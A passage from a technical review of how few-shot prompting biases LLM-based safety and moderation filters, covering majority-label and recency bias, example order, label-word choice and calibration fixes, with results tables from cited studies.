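| Without calibration | 57.2 | 67.3 | 59.1 | 54.0 |
| With calibration | 71.4 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 82.0 |

Going from one example to eight lowered the uncalibrated accuracy by 13 points but raised the calibrated accuracy by 3. The extra examples evidently helped the model tell good reviews from bad ones, but they also shifted its threshold so far that the benefit disappeared without calibration. Anyone looking only at the uncalibrated accuracy would conclude that examples confuse the model.

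Even with calibration, a single example was sometimes worse than none. On AG News, calibration raised one-shot accuracy from 33.0% to 59.6%, but it also raised zero-shot accuracy from 44.7% to 63.2%. The sentiment result also does not necessarily apply to judgments of harm. With four examples, XGLM almost stopped distinguishing hateful tweets from others, so changing the cut-off would not have helped much.

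### The same correction for a safety filter

The earlier table of three texts can illustrate this correction with "safe" and "unsafe". All the numbers are invented. Four demonstrations had lowered the log-odds of "unsafe" by 1 for every text, so the parking threat scored 0.36, the harmless crime-novel scene scored 0.23, and the filter passed both. Suppose "N/A" scores 0.50 without demonstrations and therefore 0.27 with them. Dividing each text's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives the parking threat 0.36 / 0.27 = 1.33 for "unsafe" and 0.64 / 0.73 = 0.88 for "safe", so the filter flags it again. The novel scene gets 0.85 for "unsafe" and 1.05 for "safe", so it still passes. In the version with the uneven push, where the novel scene had risen to 0.52, the corrected filter would flag both the scene and the threat.

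Contextual calibration needs an input that sits halfway between the classes, and for many safety policies an empty text belongs clearly to one class. In film reviews, "N/A" is neither praise nor complaint, but it is certainly not a threat, so a model that follows the policy in that prompt should call it safe. If the model gives "N/A" only a 0.05 probability of being unsafe, contextual calibration treats this correct judgment as a bias and moves the cut-off to 0.05. The filter would then flag the novel and many other texts. The method has also failed on hate speech, where the vocabulary of the posts creates a bias that "N/A" does not reveal.

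### Majority-label bias in newer models

Models newer than GPT-3 are still biased towards the most frequent label. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that read both images and text on two medical tasks, recognising malignant skin lesions and finding collapsed lungs on X-rays. When the researchers raised the share of examples with a positive diagnosis, keeping the total number constant, the models gave more positive diagnoses. The increase was close to linear, except in two cases where every example was positive.

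The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models, includes a test of majority-label bias with four examples from SST-2. Larger models favored the majority label less than smaller ones did, and instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow written instructions) favored it less than models without that training.

Neither experiment involved harmful text, but moderation prompts can easily become lopsided. If a prompt gives each of several harm labels as many examples as the safe class, as in Majumdar and colleagues' set-up for Bluesky, most of its examples are harmful, even though almost all the posts the model has to judge are safe.

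Even without demonstrations, a filter can build up a one-sided history if a developer sends many texts through one conversation to save money. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had twelve models answer yes-or-no questions about code, meals and forum comments (for comments, "Is this comment appropriate?"), either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions. In the one-sided histories, 90% of the earlier answers were the same. A history changed the most common verdict in 15% of all comparisons and in 11% of those about comments. Verdicts moved about twice as much on items where a model had wavered without a history as on the rest.

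The numbers in Temkit's paper show a shift towards "yes", although Temkit describes it as a pull towards "no". By the paper's definition of the bias score, a history of mostly "no" answers made "no" 11 percentage points less likely, and a history of mostly "yes" answers made "yes" 5 points more likely. When Temkit read the token probabilities of two models on the code questions, both kinds of history also raised the probability of "yes". This does not look like majority-label bias, which Temkit also treats as a separate phenomenon. Having any history seems to have mattered more than which answer dominated it. Temkit's advice to judge each text in a fresh conversation avoids a shift in either direction.

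### Does order still matter?

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gave an early reason to doubt that recency explains everything. It tested all 24 orders of four examples, two from each class, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. On film sentiment, some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. The largest model was much steadier on this task, averaging 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when classifying sentences as subjective or objective, it averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

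An order of examples that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. When Lu and colleagues ranked the orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05. Even the six possible label patterns, such as two Positives followed by two Negatives, ranked differently from model to model, which suggests that recency bias does not work the same way in every model.

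Most example orders that lowered accuracy made a model give one label far too often, as a threshold shift would. Contextual calibration, which uses the input "N/A" to estimate a model's bias toward each label, raised accuracy considerably, but large differences between orders remained. Order must therefore also affect how the model ranks texts, or the estimate from "N/A" must be imperfect.

More recent work finds smaller effects. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of examples matters as much as the choice of examples. They put each of ten example sets into ten different orders and measured accuracy for all 100 combinations. Across 15 models and a range of classification and reasoning tasks, the average standard deviation in accuracy was 1.97 percentage points when only the order changed and 2.25 when only the set changed. For GPT-5-Nano, the only proprietary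 model, order mattered slightly more than choice (2.34 against 1.98).

A standard deviation of 2 points across ten orders usually means a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst orders. The gap in 2021 was much larger, at 39 points, though the tasks and the number of orders also differ. Some cases were more sensitive than the averages suggest. GPT-5-Nano's standard deviation across orders was 6.1 points on DBPedia but only about 1 on several other tasks. Majority-label bias did not affect these figures, because every class in the classification tests had the same number of examples.

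None of those tasks concerned harm. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) examined posts and search results that advertised drugs, gambling, stolen data and other illegal goods and services. They gave models labelled examples and asked whether a text was "illicit" or "benign", or which of 12 illicit categories it belonged to, if any. To isolate the effect of order, they repeatedly shuffled the same examples and measured how much Mistral 7B's F1 score varied. The table gives the standard deviation in points on a 100-point scale.

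| Number of examples | Illicit or benign | 13 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | about 1.8 |
| 8 | 4.8 | about 1.8 |
| 16 | 1.5 | about 1.8 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Order mattered most for the two-way verdict with four or eight examples, the kind of prompt a developer is most likely to write by hand. This is probably because a two-way verdict has only one boundary, so a bias toward one label pushes all the borderline texts in the same direction. With 13 classes, it may affect only a few of them.

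Wu and colleagues also observed recency bias directly. The model raised considerably more false alarms when illicit examples were closest to the text being judged. Putting benign examples closest reduced false alarms but made the model miss more illicit posts, which is the trade-off a shifted threshold would produce.

A sufficiently relevant example could outweigh both the majority label and the most recent labels. In another experiment, the prompt contained an exact copy of the text to be judged, with the correct label, at a random position among up to 127 unrelated examples. Mistral, Llama 3.1 and one of the Phi-3 models stayed almost perfectly accurate. Qwen2.5 did worse and lost accuracy in the longest prompts. Real prompts, however, rarely contain an exact copy.

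Reordering the examples also affects the largest current models. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (June 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked ten models from seven companies to rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The prompt had five examples for each rating. The researchers compared the original order of the examples with three others: random, negative to positive, and positive to negative. They counted a rating as changed if any of the three altered it. They also ran one prompt twice, at a setting that allows random variation, to see how often ratings changed without reordering. The table gives the results for six of the models.

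| Model | Changed by reordering | Changed on a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0% | 6.0% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the reordering test was run without random variation and gave each rating several chances to change. Order still clearly affected GPT-5.4, Claude and Llama, while Qwen's ratings changed no more often than on a simple rerun. A changed rating is not necessarily worse, and many changes may have been between neighbouring ratings such as "negative" and "very negative".

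Five-point ratings also overstate the problem for filters that only output "safe" or "unsafe". When Wang and colleagues merged the ratings into two classes in tests of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the share of verdicts that changed between random and sorted orders fell by 36 to 47 percentage points. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that the two-way verdict was more sensitive with few examples, but they measured F1, which changes only when the errors change overall. Wang and colleagues counted every changed verdict, even when the changes cancelled out.

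### Balancing and mixing the labels

Using the same number of examples for each class removes the cause of majority-label bias, and mixing the classes avoids a long run of one label at the end of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that mixing the labels gave better accuracy than grouping them in blocks once a prompt had 32 or more examples. Both precautions are easy to take, but they are not always enough.

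Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, showed this with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They used XSTest, a collection of dangerous requests and harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, and tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Two were ordinary language models. The other three were diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Half of the test requests were safe. Given eight examples with alternating labels, the models answered "safe" this often:

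| Model | Type | Answered "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | diffusion | 35% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | diffusion | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ordinary | 10% |
| iLLaDA-8B-Base | diffusion | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | ordinary | 0% |

No arrangement of the labels helped iLLaDA or Qwen3.5. Guo and Yuan tried alternating, grouped and shuffled labels with 4 to 30 examples, and neither model answered "safe" more than 3% of the time. Without examples, iLLaDA had leaned slightly towards "safe", so the balanced examples created its bias against that answer. The label words seem largely responsible, since both models did well with some other pairs of words.

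The order of the labels did matter for other models. LLaDA-Instruct could still tell the classes apart when labels alternated, but when examples with the same label were grouped together, its share of "safe" answers fell from 20% with 12 examples to 5% with 30. Adding more alternating examples helped Llama-3, whose answers gradually moved back towards an even split.

Strictly alternating the labels may also cause a problem. With the label words "true" and "false", Llama-3 answered "true" 79% to 91% of the time when a longer list of examples ended in "false", but only 28% to 44% of the time when it ended in "true". This is the opposite of recency bias, and the model may have been continuing the pattern, since the next label after "true, false, true" is "false". On the safety task, odd and even numbers of examples also sometimes gave different results, in the opposite direction from recency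 and majority-label bias. A random mix that does not end in a run of one label would avoid giving the model a pattern to continue.

An even split of example labels may not be the right target either. Zhao and colleagues tested on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so any lean toward one label reduced accuracy. On a stream like Bluesky's, where few posts are unsafe, extra safe examples could improve precision by making the filter more reluctant to flag, but it would also miss more harmful posts. A developer who wants that trade-off can get it more predictably by choosing a cut-off than by adding examples.

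### Correcting the scores afterwards

Guo and Yuan also tested whether calibration could correct models that had settled on one label, using 45 such cases across 20 pairs of label words, most of them unrelated to safety. Contextual calibration, which subtracts the log-odds for the input "N/A", restored a reasonable balance of answers in 16 cases. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average log-odds over a batch of test texts, restored balance in all 45 and accuracy in 36. In those 36 cases, the model could still tell the classes apart and only its decision threshold was off, while in the other nine it had no useful signal left for calibration to recover.

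Batch calibration works so well here because the test texts were split evenly between the two classes. Subtracting the average puts the cut-off near the middle of the batch, so about half of the texts fall on each side. On a stream where 3% of posts are unsafe, the same correction could flag about half of all posts. To avoid this, a developer would have to assemble a batch with a known mix of safe and unsafe texts or aim for a different share of flagged texts.

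Wang and colleagues found that contextual calibration lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by 2.9 percentage points across five datasets, two of which contained hateful or offensive tweets. It also made the model slightly more sensitive to which number stood for which rating. They did not check whether calibration reduced sensitivity to the order of examples.

Another approach is to run the same examples in several orders and average the results. Suppose that one order adds b to a text's log-odds and the reverse order subtracts b. If S is the score without any recency bias, then

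( (S + b) + (S − b) ) / 2 = S

and the bias cancels out. Real pushes won't be exactly equal and opposite, but averaging should still shrink them. Majority-label bias survives, because every order contains the same number of each label. Two orders also double the cost.

Wang and colleagues combined the ratings from two example orders, one sorted upwards and one downwards, and average accuracy fell by 0.4 points, well within the variation between their runs. But they averaged the final ratings rather than the probabilities. With two classes numbered 1 and 2, every disagreement averages 1.5, and the rounding rule assigns them all to the same class. A safety filter would therefore label every disputed case "unsafe" or every disputed case "safe", depending on the rule. Averaging the log-odds, where they are available, avoids the problem.

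### Searching for a good order

If some orders work better than others, a developer can try several and keep the best. *Order Matters* tried up to 128 random orders and chose among them using a separate set of labelled texts. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders gave more than 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 labelled texts were enough to identify the best order.

The size of the gain varied widely. On classifying encyclopedia articles into 14 topics, Llama-3.1-8B rose from an average of 32.6% to 63.7%, while Qwen2.5-7B rose from 77.4% to 79.5%. The best orders were also specific to their task. With two collections of maths problems, an order chosen on one did no better than average on the other. Since good orders do not carry over between models either, a developer would have to repeat the search after every change of model or policy.

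Lu and colleagues proposed a search that requires no additional labels. The model first generates a set of unlabelled texts that resemble the examples. Each candidate order then classifies these texts, and the search picks the order with the highest entropy,

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the share of texts that received label y. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally common, so this rules out orders that make the model give one answer all the time. It improved accuracy by 13% on average, in relative terms, for GPT-2 and GPT-3. For a safety filter, it would only make sense if about half of the generated texts were harmful.

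The method does much less for newer models. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, compared several searches on five text-classification tasks, none of them about harm. With four examples, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 71.2% both in a fixed order and in the order with the highest entropy. Their own search gives each example a score that determines how likely it is to come early, then repeatedly samples orders, tests them on labelled texts, and adjusts the scores to favour the best orders. This raised the average to 73.7% with four examples and from 74.3% to 76.9% with 32. Nearly all of the benefit came from a few tasks. With 32 examples, the search gained 7.5 points on telling subjective from objective sentences but only half a point on film reviews.

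The labelled texts could be better used to set the cut-off than to search for a better order. Testing 32 orders on 250 texts takes 8,000 calls to the model, while running a single order takes 250 and provides the scores needed to set the cut-off. In the GPT-3 example, moving the cut-off was enough to reach 94%. Searching for a better order makes sense only if the ranking is still poor after that.

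### Adding more examples

Adding examples can make their order matter less or more, depending on how they are arranged. In Wu and colleagues' test, the standard deviation between random orders fell from 4.8 points with eight examples to 0.6 with 64. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the share of verdicts that changed with order fell by 7 to 17 percentage points when they cut the number of examples from five per class to one.

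The two results are compatible, because Wu and colleagues compared random orders with each other, while Wang and colleagues compared a random order with sorted ones. The last few labels in a random order are usually mixed, and the differences between random orders tend to even out when there are many examples. But when the labels are sorted, adding examples lengthens the final block of identical labels. Wu and colleagues also found that grouping the labels began to hurt performance at 32 examples. Adding examples therefore makes a prompt more stable only if the developer keeps the labels mixed.

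Even random mixing did not help the older models. Zhao and colleagues still saw large differences in results between prompts with 16 examples, and Lu and colleagues found that GPT-2's results sometimes varied more with example order as the number of examples grew. Mistral 7B may have become steadier because it is a later, instruction-tuned model.

The position of the whole block of examples also matters. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested different positions on ten open models. Placing the examples at the very start gave the most accurate and stable results, with gains of up to 6 points. When Wang and colleagues placed the examples after the text to be judged, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 26 points of accuracy. In that layout, the prompt ends with an example that is already labeled instead of the blank label that the model has to fill in.

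## How the choice of label words changes the answer

Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "no" and "yes" can change a filter's verdicts even though the policy and the text to be judged stay the same. The filter compares the probabilities of the label words, which depend partly on how people used those words in the training text. A label word that is rare or has many synonyms can therefore get a lower probability, regardless of the text being judged.

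### Common and rare label words

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favored more common label words, which they call common token bias. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia articles into 14 topics that were equally common in the test, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, the rate at which it gave a label had a correlation of 0.67 with the label word's frequency in Google's Ngram counts. The bias also appeared when GPT-3 completed factual statements. It often answered with a well-known name such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one.

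A correlation of 0.67 means word frequency accounts for a little under half of the variation between topics. The measurement comes from prompts without examples, so it doesn't show how much of the bias remains once the prompt includes examples with the label words.

"Safe" is a much more common word than "unsafe", so word frequency alone should make a filter favour "safe". But two models in Guo and Yuan's tests almost never answered "safe", so something other than word frequency must have caused that failure.

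### Competition between synonyms

In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman, West and colleagues describe how an answer can also lose probability to other wordings of the same idea. In one of their test questions, the options for what a person should use to submerge himself in water are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A language model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", a correct answer that is not on the list. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher. Similarly, GPT-3 picked "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picked "Canada" when the other option was "U.S. of A."

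A moderation filter could misjudge a message because the model splits its probability among several words that mean "unsafe". Suppose that, after a threatening message, the model gives a probability of 0.30 to "safe", 0.10 to "unsafe", 0.25 to "dangerous", 0.10 to "threatening" and 0.25 to words that express no verdict. The probabilities of the words that mean "unsafe" add up to 0.45, but the filter compares only the two label words, "safe" and "unsafe", and answers "safe".

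Adding up the probabilities of a label's synonyms would solve the problem if a developer could list them all. Lin and colleagues used five words per class but counted only the most probable word, so they did not get this benefit.

### The domain-conditional correction

Holtzman and colleagues avoid the list. They compare each answer's probability with what it would have been without the question. The starting point is pointwise mutual information, which measures how much a text x raises the probability of an answer y:

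PMI(x, y) = log( P(y | x) / P(y) )

P(y), the probability of the answer with no context at all, turned out to be unreliable, especially for rare phrases. They therefore estimate it after a short phrase typical of the task, usually the end of the prompt, such as "because" for questions about causes. This phrase stands for the domain, and the score becomes

score(y) = P(y | x, domain) / P(y | domain)

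By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals

P(x | y, domain) / P(x | domain)

The denominator is now the same for every answer, so the answer that makes the text x most probable scores highest. Because every answer is scored on the same string, an answer no longer loses probability to its synonyms.

In the moderation example, suppose that the phrase "The moderation label is:", with no text before it, gives 0.02 to "unsafe" and 0.10 to "safe". The scores are

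unsafe: 0.10 / 0.02 = 5

safe: 0.30 / 0.10 = 3

and the verdict changes to "unsafe". The message made "unsafe" five times as probable as usual and "safe" only three times.

With a fixed pair of label words, the two denominators are the same for every text, so the correction works like contextual calibration. It adds a constant to the log-odds of "unsafe", here 1.61, which lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.17 (0.02 / 0.12). It can also remove a justified lean towards "safe" as if the wording had caused it.

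The table shows what the correction did for GPT-3 without examples, in percent accuracy.

| Test | Possible answers | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment (SST-2) | 2 | 53.7 → 72.3 | 54.5 → 80.0 | 69.0 → 81.0 | 63.6 → 71.4 |
| Question types (TREC) | 6 | 29.4 → 57.2 | 30.2 → 61.6 | 34.0 → 32.4 | 47.2 → 58.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 69.0 → 67.9 | 64.2 → 57.4 | 69.8 → 70.3 | 75.4 → 74.7 |
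| Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) | 2 | 58.5 → 53.5 | 61.0 → 61.0 | 61.1 → 60.3 | 62.5 → 64.0 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 5, different each time | 33.2 → 44.7 | 40.0 → 50.3 | 48.8 → 58.5 | 61.0 → 66.7 |

Across 16 such tests, the correction gave the best result or tied for it in 62.5% to 87% of cases, depending on model size. It greatly improved results on film sentiment but did not help on yes-or-no questions. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the questions being too hard for nearly all of their models, regardless of how the answers were scored.

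It is less certain that competition between synonyms explains the gains. Holtzman and colleagues removed the competition by reversing a test about causes and effects. The original test asked whether "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM" was the more probable continuation of "The bar closed because". The reversed test asked which of the two made "the bar closed" more probable. If competition had been lowering the models' uncorrected accuracy, the reversal should have raised it. Accuracy rose for four of the eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for one. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences were less natural, which may have hidden a benefit from removing competition.

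### What demonstrations do to the competition

On film sentiment, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 88.1% accuracy with four examples and no correction, compared with 72.3% with the correction and no examples. Zhao and colleagues' four-shot average for a model of the same size was far lower, so the result depends heavily on the prompt. Adding the correction to the examples did not improve this model's accuracy further, and it lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 92.9% to 79.8%. This may be because Holtzman and colleagues took the denominators from a prompt without examples. If the examples have already offset the model's bias against a label word, dividing by the old baseline corrects for that bias a second time.

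Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, looked for a way to tell how much harm the competition could be doing. They add up the probabilities of the listed answers. Whatever is left over is the most that synonyms can have taken. If the leftover is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers, synonyms cannot have changed the outcome, even if all of it belonged to the runner-up:

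1 − (sum over listed answers) < P(first) − P(second)

The parking remark gets 0.54 for "unsafe" and 0.36 for "safe". It passes this test because the leftover is 0.10 and the gap is 0.18. The threatening message above fails because its leftover is 0.60 and its gap is 0.20.

Wiegreffe and colleagues then varied the number of examples and how the prompt presented the possible answers. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that two models each assigned to the listed answers to exam questions from MMLU. The second, text-davinci-003, is a later OpenAI model with further training.

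| Model | Answers in the prompt | No examples | 1 example | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175B | not shown | 1.2 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3, 175B | listed as words | 39.0 | 80.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-3, 175B | listed with letters | 67.5 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | not shown | 1.2 | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | listed as words | 91.0 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | listed with letters | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

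A single example was enough to concentrate GPT-3's probability on the answer choices, but only when the prompt listed them. With lettered answers, the share of questions on which synonyms could not have changed the answer rose from 1% to 88%. For text-davinci-003, listing the choices was nearly enough on its own.

A moderation prompt normally names its label words, and every demonstration repeats one of them. In these tests, however, each question had its own set of answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that examples may have a larger effect when all questions share the same labels, as they do in a safety filter.

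Competition between synonyms is mainly a problem for zero-shot prompts, because in-context examples largely remove it. It can explain why two zero-shot prompts with different label words disagree, and why a weak zero-shot prompt improves with examples. It is a poor explanation for a filter that gets worse when a developer adds examples.

Getting a model to put more probability on the possible answers does not guarantee better accuracy. With one example in the prompt, the open model OPT 30B put 2.5% of its probability on the possible answers when the prompt did not show them, and 97.9% when the prompt listed them with letters. Its accuracy fell from 33.9% to 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The same change raised text-davinci-003's accuracy from 47.5% to 65.3%, but adding the domain-conditional correction lowered it to 52.9%. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend listing the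 answers with letters and skipping the correction for models trained to follow instructions. For models trained only to predict text, they recommend leaving the answers out of the prompt and applying the correction.

### Labels missing from the examples

Examples can also make a model rarely use a label that the developer wanted to keep. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight examples such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog" and asked them to classify another description. When all eight examples had the label "cat", the models recognised at most 12% of the dogs, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced examples. With one "dog" label and seven "cat" labels, the largest model, Qwen3-8B, recognised 42% of the dogs, up from 0% when every label was "cat".

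This could be an extreme case of majority-label bias, but another experiment suggests that the models also treat the example labels as the complete list of possible answers. Liu replaced the labels with five nonsense words, "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", so that no label dominated. Four models gave these words 42% to 67% of their probability and "dog" less than 0.2%.

Such a model would rarely use a moderation category that has no example in the prompt. The effect may be weaker in deployed filters, which usually run on instruction-tuned models and list every category in the policy. Instruction-tuned models showed the same failure when Liu gave them plain text. For one of them, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the drop caused by one-sided labels shrank to 18 percentage points when Liu used the chat format from its training.

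### Label words in tests on harmful text

Wu and colleagues compared label words in their study of illicit posts. They gave Mistral 7B the same kind of examples with four sets of labels: "benign" and "illicit", the same two words swapped, the digits 0 and 1, and the letters A and B. When the prompt had fewer than 16 examples, "benign" and "illicit" in their usual meanings did best and the other labels did poorly. With 32 or more examples, the other labels did as well or slightly better.

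The likely reason is that "illicit" describes the class before the model reads any examples, whereas the model has to learn what "B" means from the examples. With 13 classes, names such as "porn" and "gambling" performed much better than arbitrary symbols at every number of examples tested. A developer with four or eight demonstrations therefore risks worse results by replacing meaningful labels with codes, at least with a model like this one.

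The answer format had less effect on a larger and more recent model. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 to judge comments from news websites, giving it no examples. The model answered with a letter, but the options that the letters stood for varied. The table shows how many of 88,951 comments it flagged and how well it agreed with crowd workers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

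| Options | Flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Very toxic, toxic, hard to say, not toxic | 22.5% | 0.26 |
| The same four, starting with "not toxic" | 20.1% | 0.28 |
| Yes, no | 20.6% | 0.29 |

The crowd workers had found 8.1% of the comments toxic. The model's rate differed from theirs by at least 12 percentage points, and changing the answer options shifted it by only about two. Yue also reworded the question each time, so the change in options may not have caused even that shift.

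Numbers also helped by allowing a finer choice of cut-off. On a sample of 60,668 comments, the four-option format flagged 22.3% and reached a kappa of 0.24. Its only stricter setting, counting only "very toxic", flagged 0.9% and lowered kappa to 0.09. When Yue asked for a rating from 0 to 100 and flagged everything from 43 upwards, the model flagged 8.2% of the comments and kappa rose to 0.32. A developer who cannot see a model's probabilities can use such a rating to set a cut-off, although the best cut-off here came from comparing the ratings with the crowd's labels.

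Other models can still fail with "safe" and "unsafe", as two did in Guo and Yuan's tests. Label words can therefore cause a few-shot failure, but by biasing the model towards one of the listed words, not through competition from unlisted ones. Running the same demonstrations with two or three pairs of label words on a few hundred labelled texts would reveal such a bias, and comparing AUCs would show whether a different cut-off could fix it.

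### Written answers and fixed schemas

Many filters search the model's written answer for a label instead of using the probabilities of the label words. A synonym then causes a different kind of error, because a program that searches for "unsafe" may fail to classify "This is dangerous". In Wu and colleagues' tests, a small Gemma model failed to give one of the prescribed labels in up to 59% of cases, and they dropped it from the study.

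Current models fail far less often. In Yue's main test, only 0.012% of Claude Haiku's answers contained no usable letter. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed 0.079% of the time, and 0.311% when the prompt also showed the comment that the text replied to. In most of these failures, Sonnet began with an explanation and reached the five-token limit. Yue counted Haiku's unusable answers as "not toxic", which is harmless at that rate. A filter that did the same with a model like Gemma would let through a great deal of harmful text that the model never judged safe.

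The search rule can also introduce errors. For most of the tests, Yue's program recorded the first option letter that stood alone as a word, so it would count an answer that began "A harmless remark" as option A, "very toxic".

A schema prevents unreadable answers by allowing the model to produce only the listed labels. At each step, the software sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and rescales the rest. If each label is a single token, this is the same as dividing each label's probability by the total for both labels. In the threatening-message example, "unsafe" at 0.10 and "safe" at 0.30 become 0.25 and 0.75, so the answer is still "safe". The 0.35 that the model had placed on "dangerous" and "threatening" is discarded rather than added to "unsafe". A schema therefore guarantees a valid label but doesn't correct common token bias or competition between synonyms.

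Labels made of several tokens can add a further distortion. Suppose a model splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe". It gives "safe" a probability of 0.25 and "un" a probability of 0.30, of which 0.20 would lead to "unsafe" and 0.10 to "unclear". Comparing whole words favours "safe", by 0.25 to 0.20. But under a schema that works token by token, the model picks "un", by 0.30 to 0.25, and can then only complete it as "unsafe", so the probability of "unclear" is counted towards "unsafe".

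*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that a model's preference between possible answers can become stable before the answer appears in the text, so a model that reasons first may settle on a verdict before it reaches the label. But the measured preference depended somewhat on how the researchers presented the label. They scored 250 cases both with the bare label and with the label inside a final-answer line. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.994 but favoured different answers in 8% of the cases, presumably those where the two answers scored almost equally.

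The form of the output can matter much more when a text may have several labels, as a post that is both hateful and threatening does. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) trained Mistral 7B to answer with single letters, full label names or a JSON list. F1 was 0.753, 0.785 and 0.850 respectively on a task with one label per document, and 0.262, 0.277 and 0.838 on a task with several. These were single training runs on tasks unrelated to harm, and a model that is prompted without fine-tuning may respond differently.

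## How the vocabulary of harmful text biases the verdict

Harmless posts about immigrants, religion, race and sex share much of their vocabulary with hateful ones. A hate-speech filter that associates those words with hate may tend to label posts "hate" whatever they mean. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, named this tendency domain-label bias and found that adding examples to the prompt did not remove it.

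### A test with scrambled tweets

Fei and colleagues strung together random words from a collection of tweets, roughly half of which were hateful. These strings had no grammar and mixed words from hateful and harmless tweets, so they contained little evidence for either label. Yet GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. When the random words came from English in general, it favored neither label. Random words from film reviews did not produce a similar bias in sentiment classification.

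The size of the bias is the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

bias = ½ Σ | P(y | random English words) − P(y | random domain words) |

The sum runs over the labels y, and each random string is as long as an average text in the collection. If general English gives each label exactly 0.5, the bias for the hateful tweets is

½ ( |0.50 − 0.95| + |0.50 − 0.05| ) = 0.45

With an even split as the starting point, the highest possible value is 0.5.

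Across 24 datasets, the bias was largest for detection tasks, such as finding hate speech, offensive language and irony, and smallest for logical inference. The datasets with the most bias were largely the same across five models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Fei and colleagues suggest that the models learned these associations from ordinary text. Medical notes, for example, mostly describe people with health problems, so common clinical words may make a model favour "sick" over "healthy". They add that hate-speech test sets often include harmless posts that look hateful, which could produce the same pattern.

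"Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning" distinguishes three kinds of label bias, one for each part of P(y | x, C). Vanilla-label bias is a preference for a label word y regardless of the prompt, and includes common token bias. Context-label bias comes from the context C, and includes majority-label bias and recency bias. Domain-label bias comes from the typical vocabulary of the texts x.

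### Adding examples to a biased prompt

GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 both did worse with examples than without on three sets of tweets (hateful, offensive and ironic), though the drop was smaller with sixteen examples than with eight. GPT-J's average macro-F1 was 56.0 with no examples, 50.8 with eight and 53.7 with sixteen. GPT-3's was 51.5, 47.4 and 48.0.

On the hateful tweets alone, GPT-J scored 32.8 with eight examples. A program that always answered "hate" would score about 33 on evenly split classes, the average of an F1 of 67 for "hate" and 0 for "neutral". GPT-J labeled most tweets as hateful, whichever examples it was given. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones on these three datasets.

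### Why "N/A" misses the bias

Contextual calibration, which measures a prompt's lean with the input "N/A", did not help much here. A simplified sum shows why. Write the log-odds of "hate" for a text x as

L(x) = a + c + d + m(x)

where a is the lean towards the label word itself, c the lean from the instruction and examples, d the lean from the vocabulary, and m(x) the evidence in what this text means. "N/A" contains none of the vocabulary, so its log-odds are about a + c. Subtracting them leaves d + m(x), with the vocabulary bias intact.

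Random words from the tweets have log-odds of about a + c + d, and subtracting those leaves m(x). This is domain-context calibration. Fei and colleagues average the label probabilities over M random strings and divide by the result:

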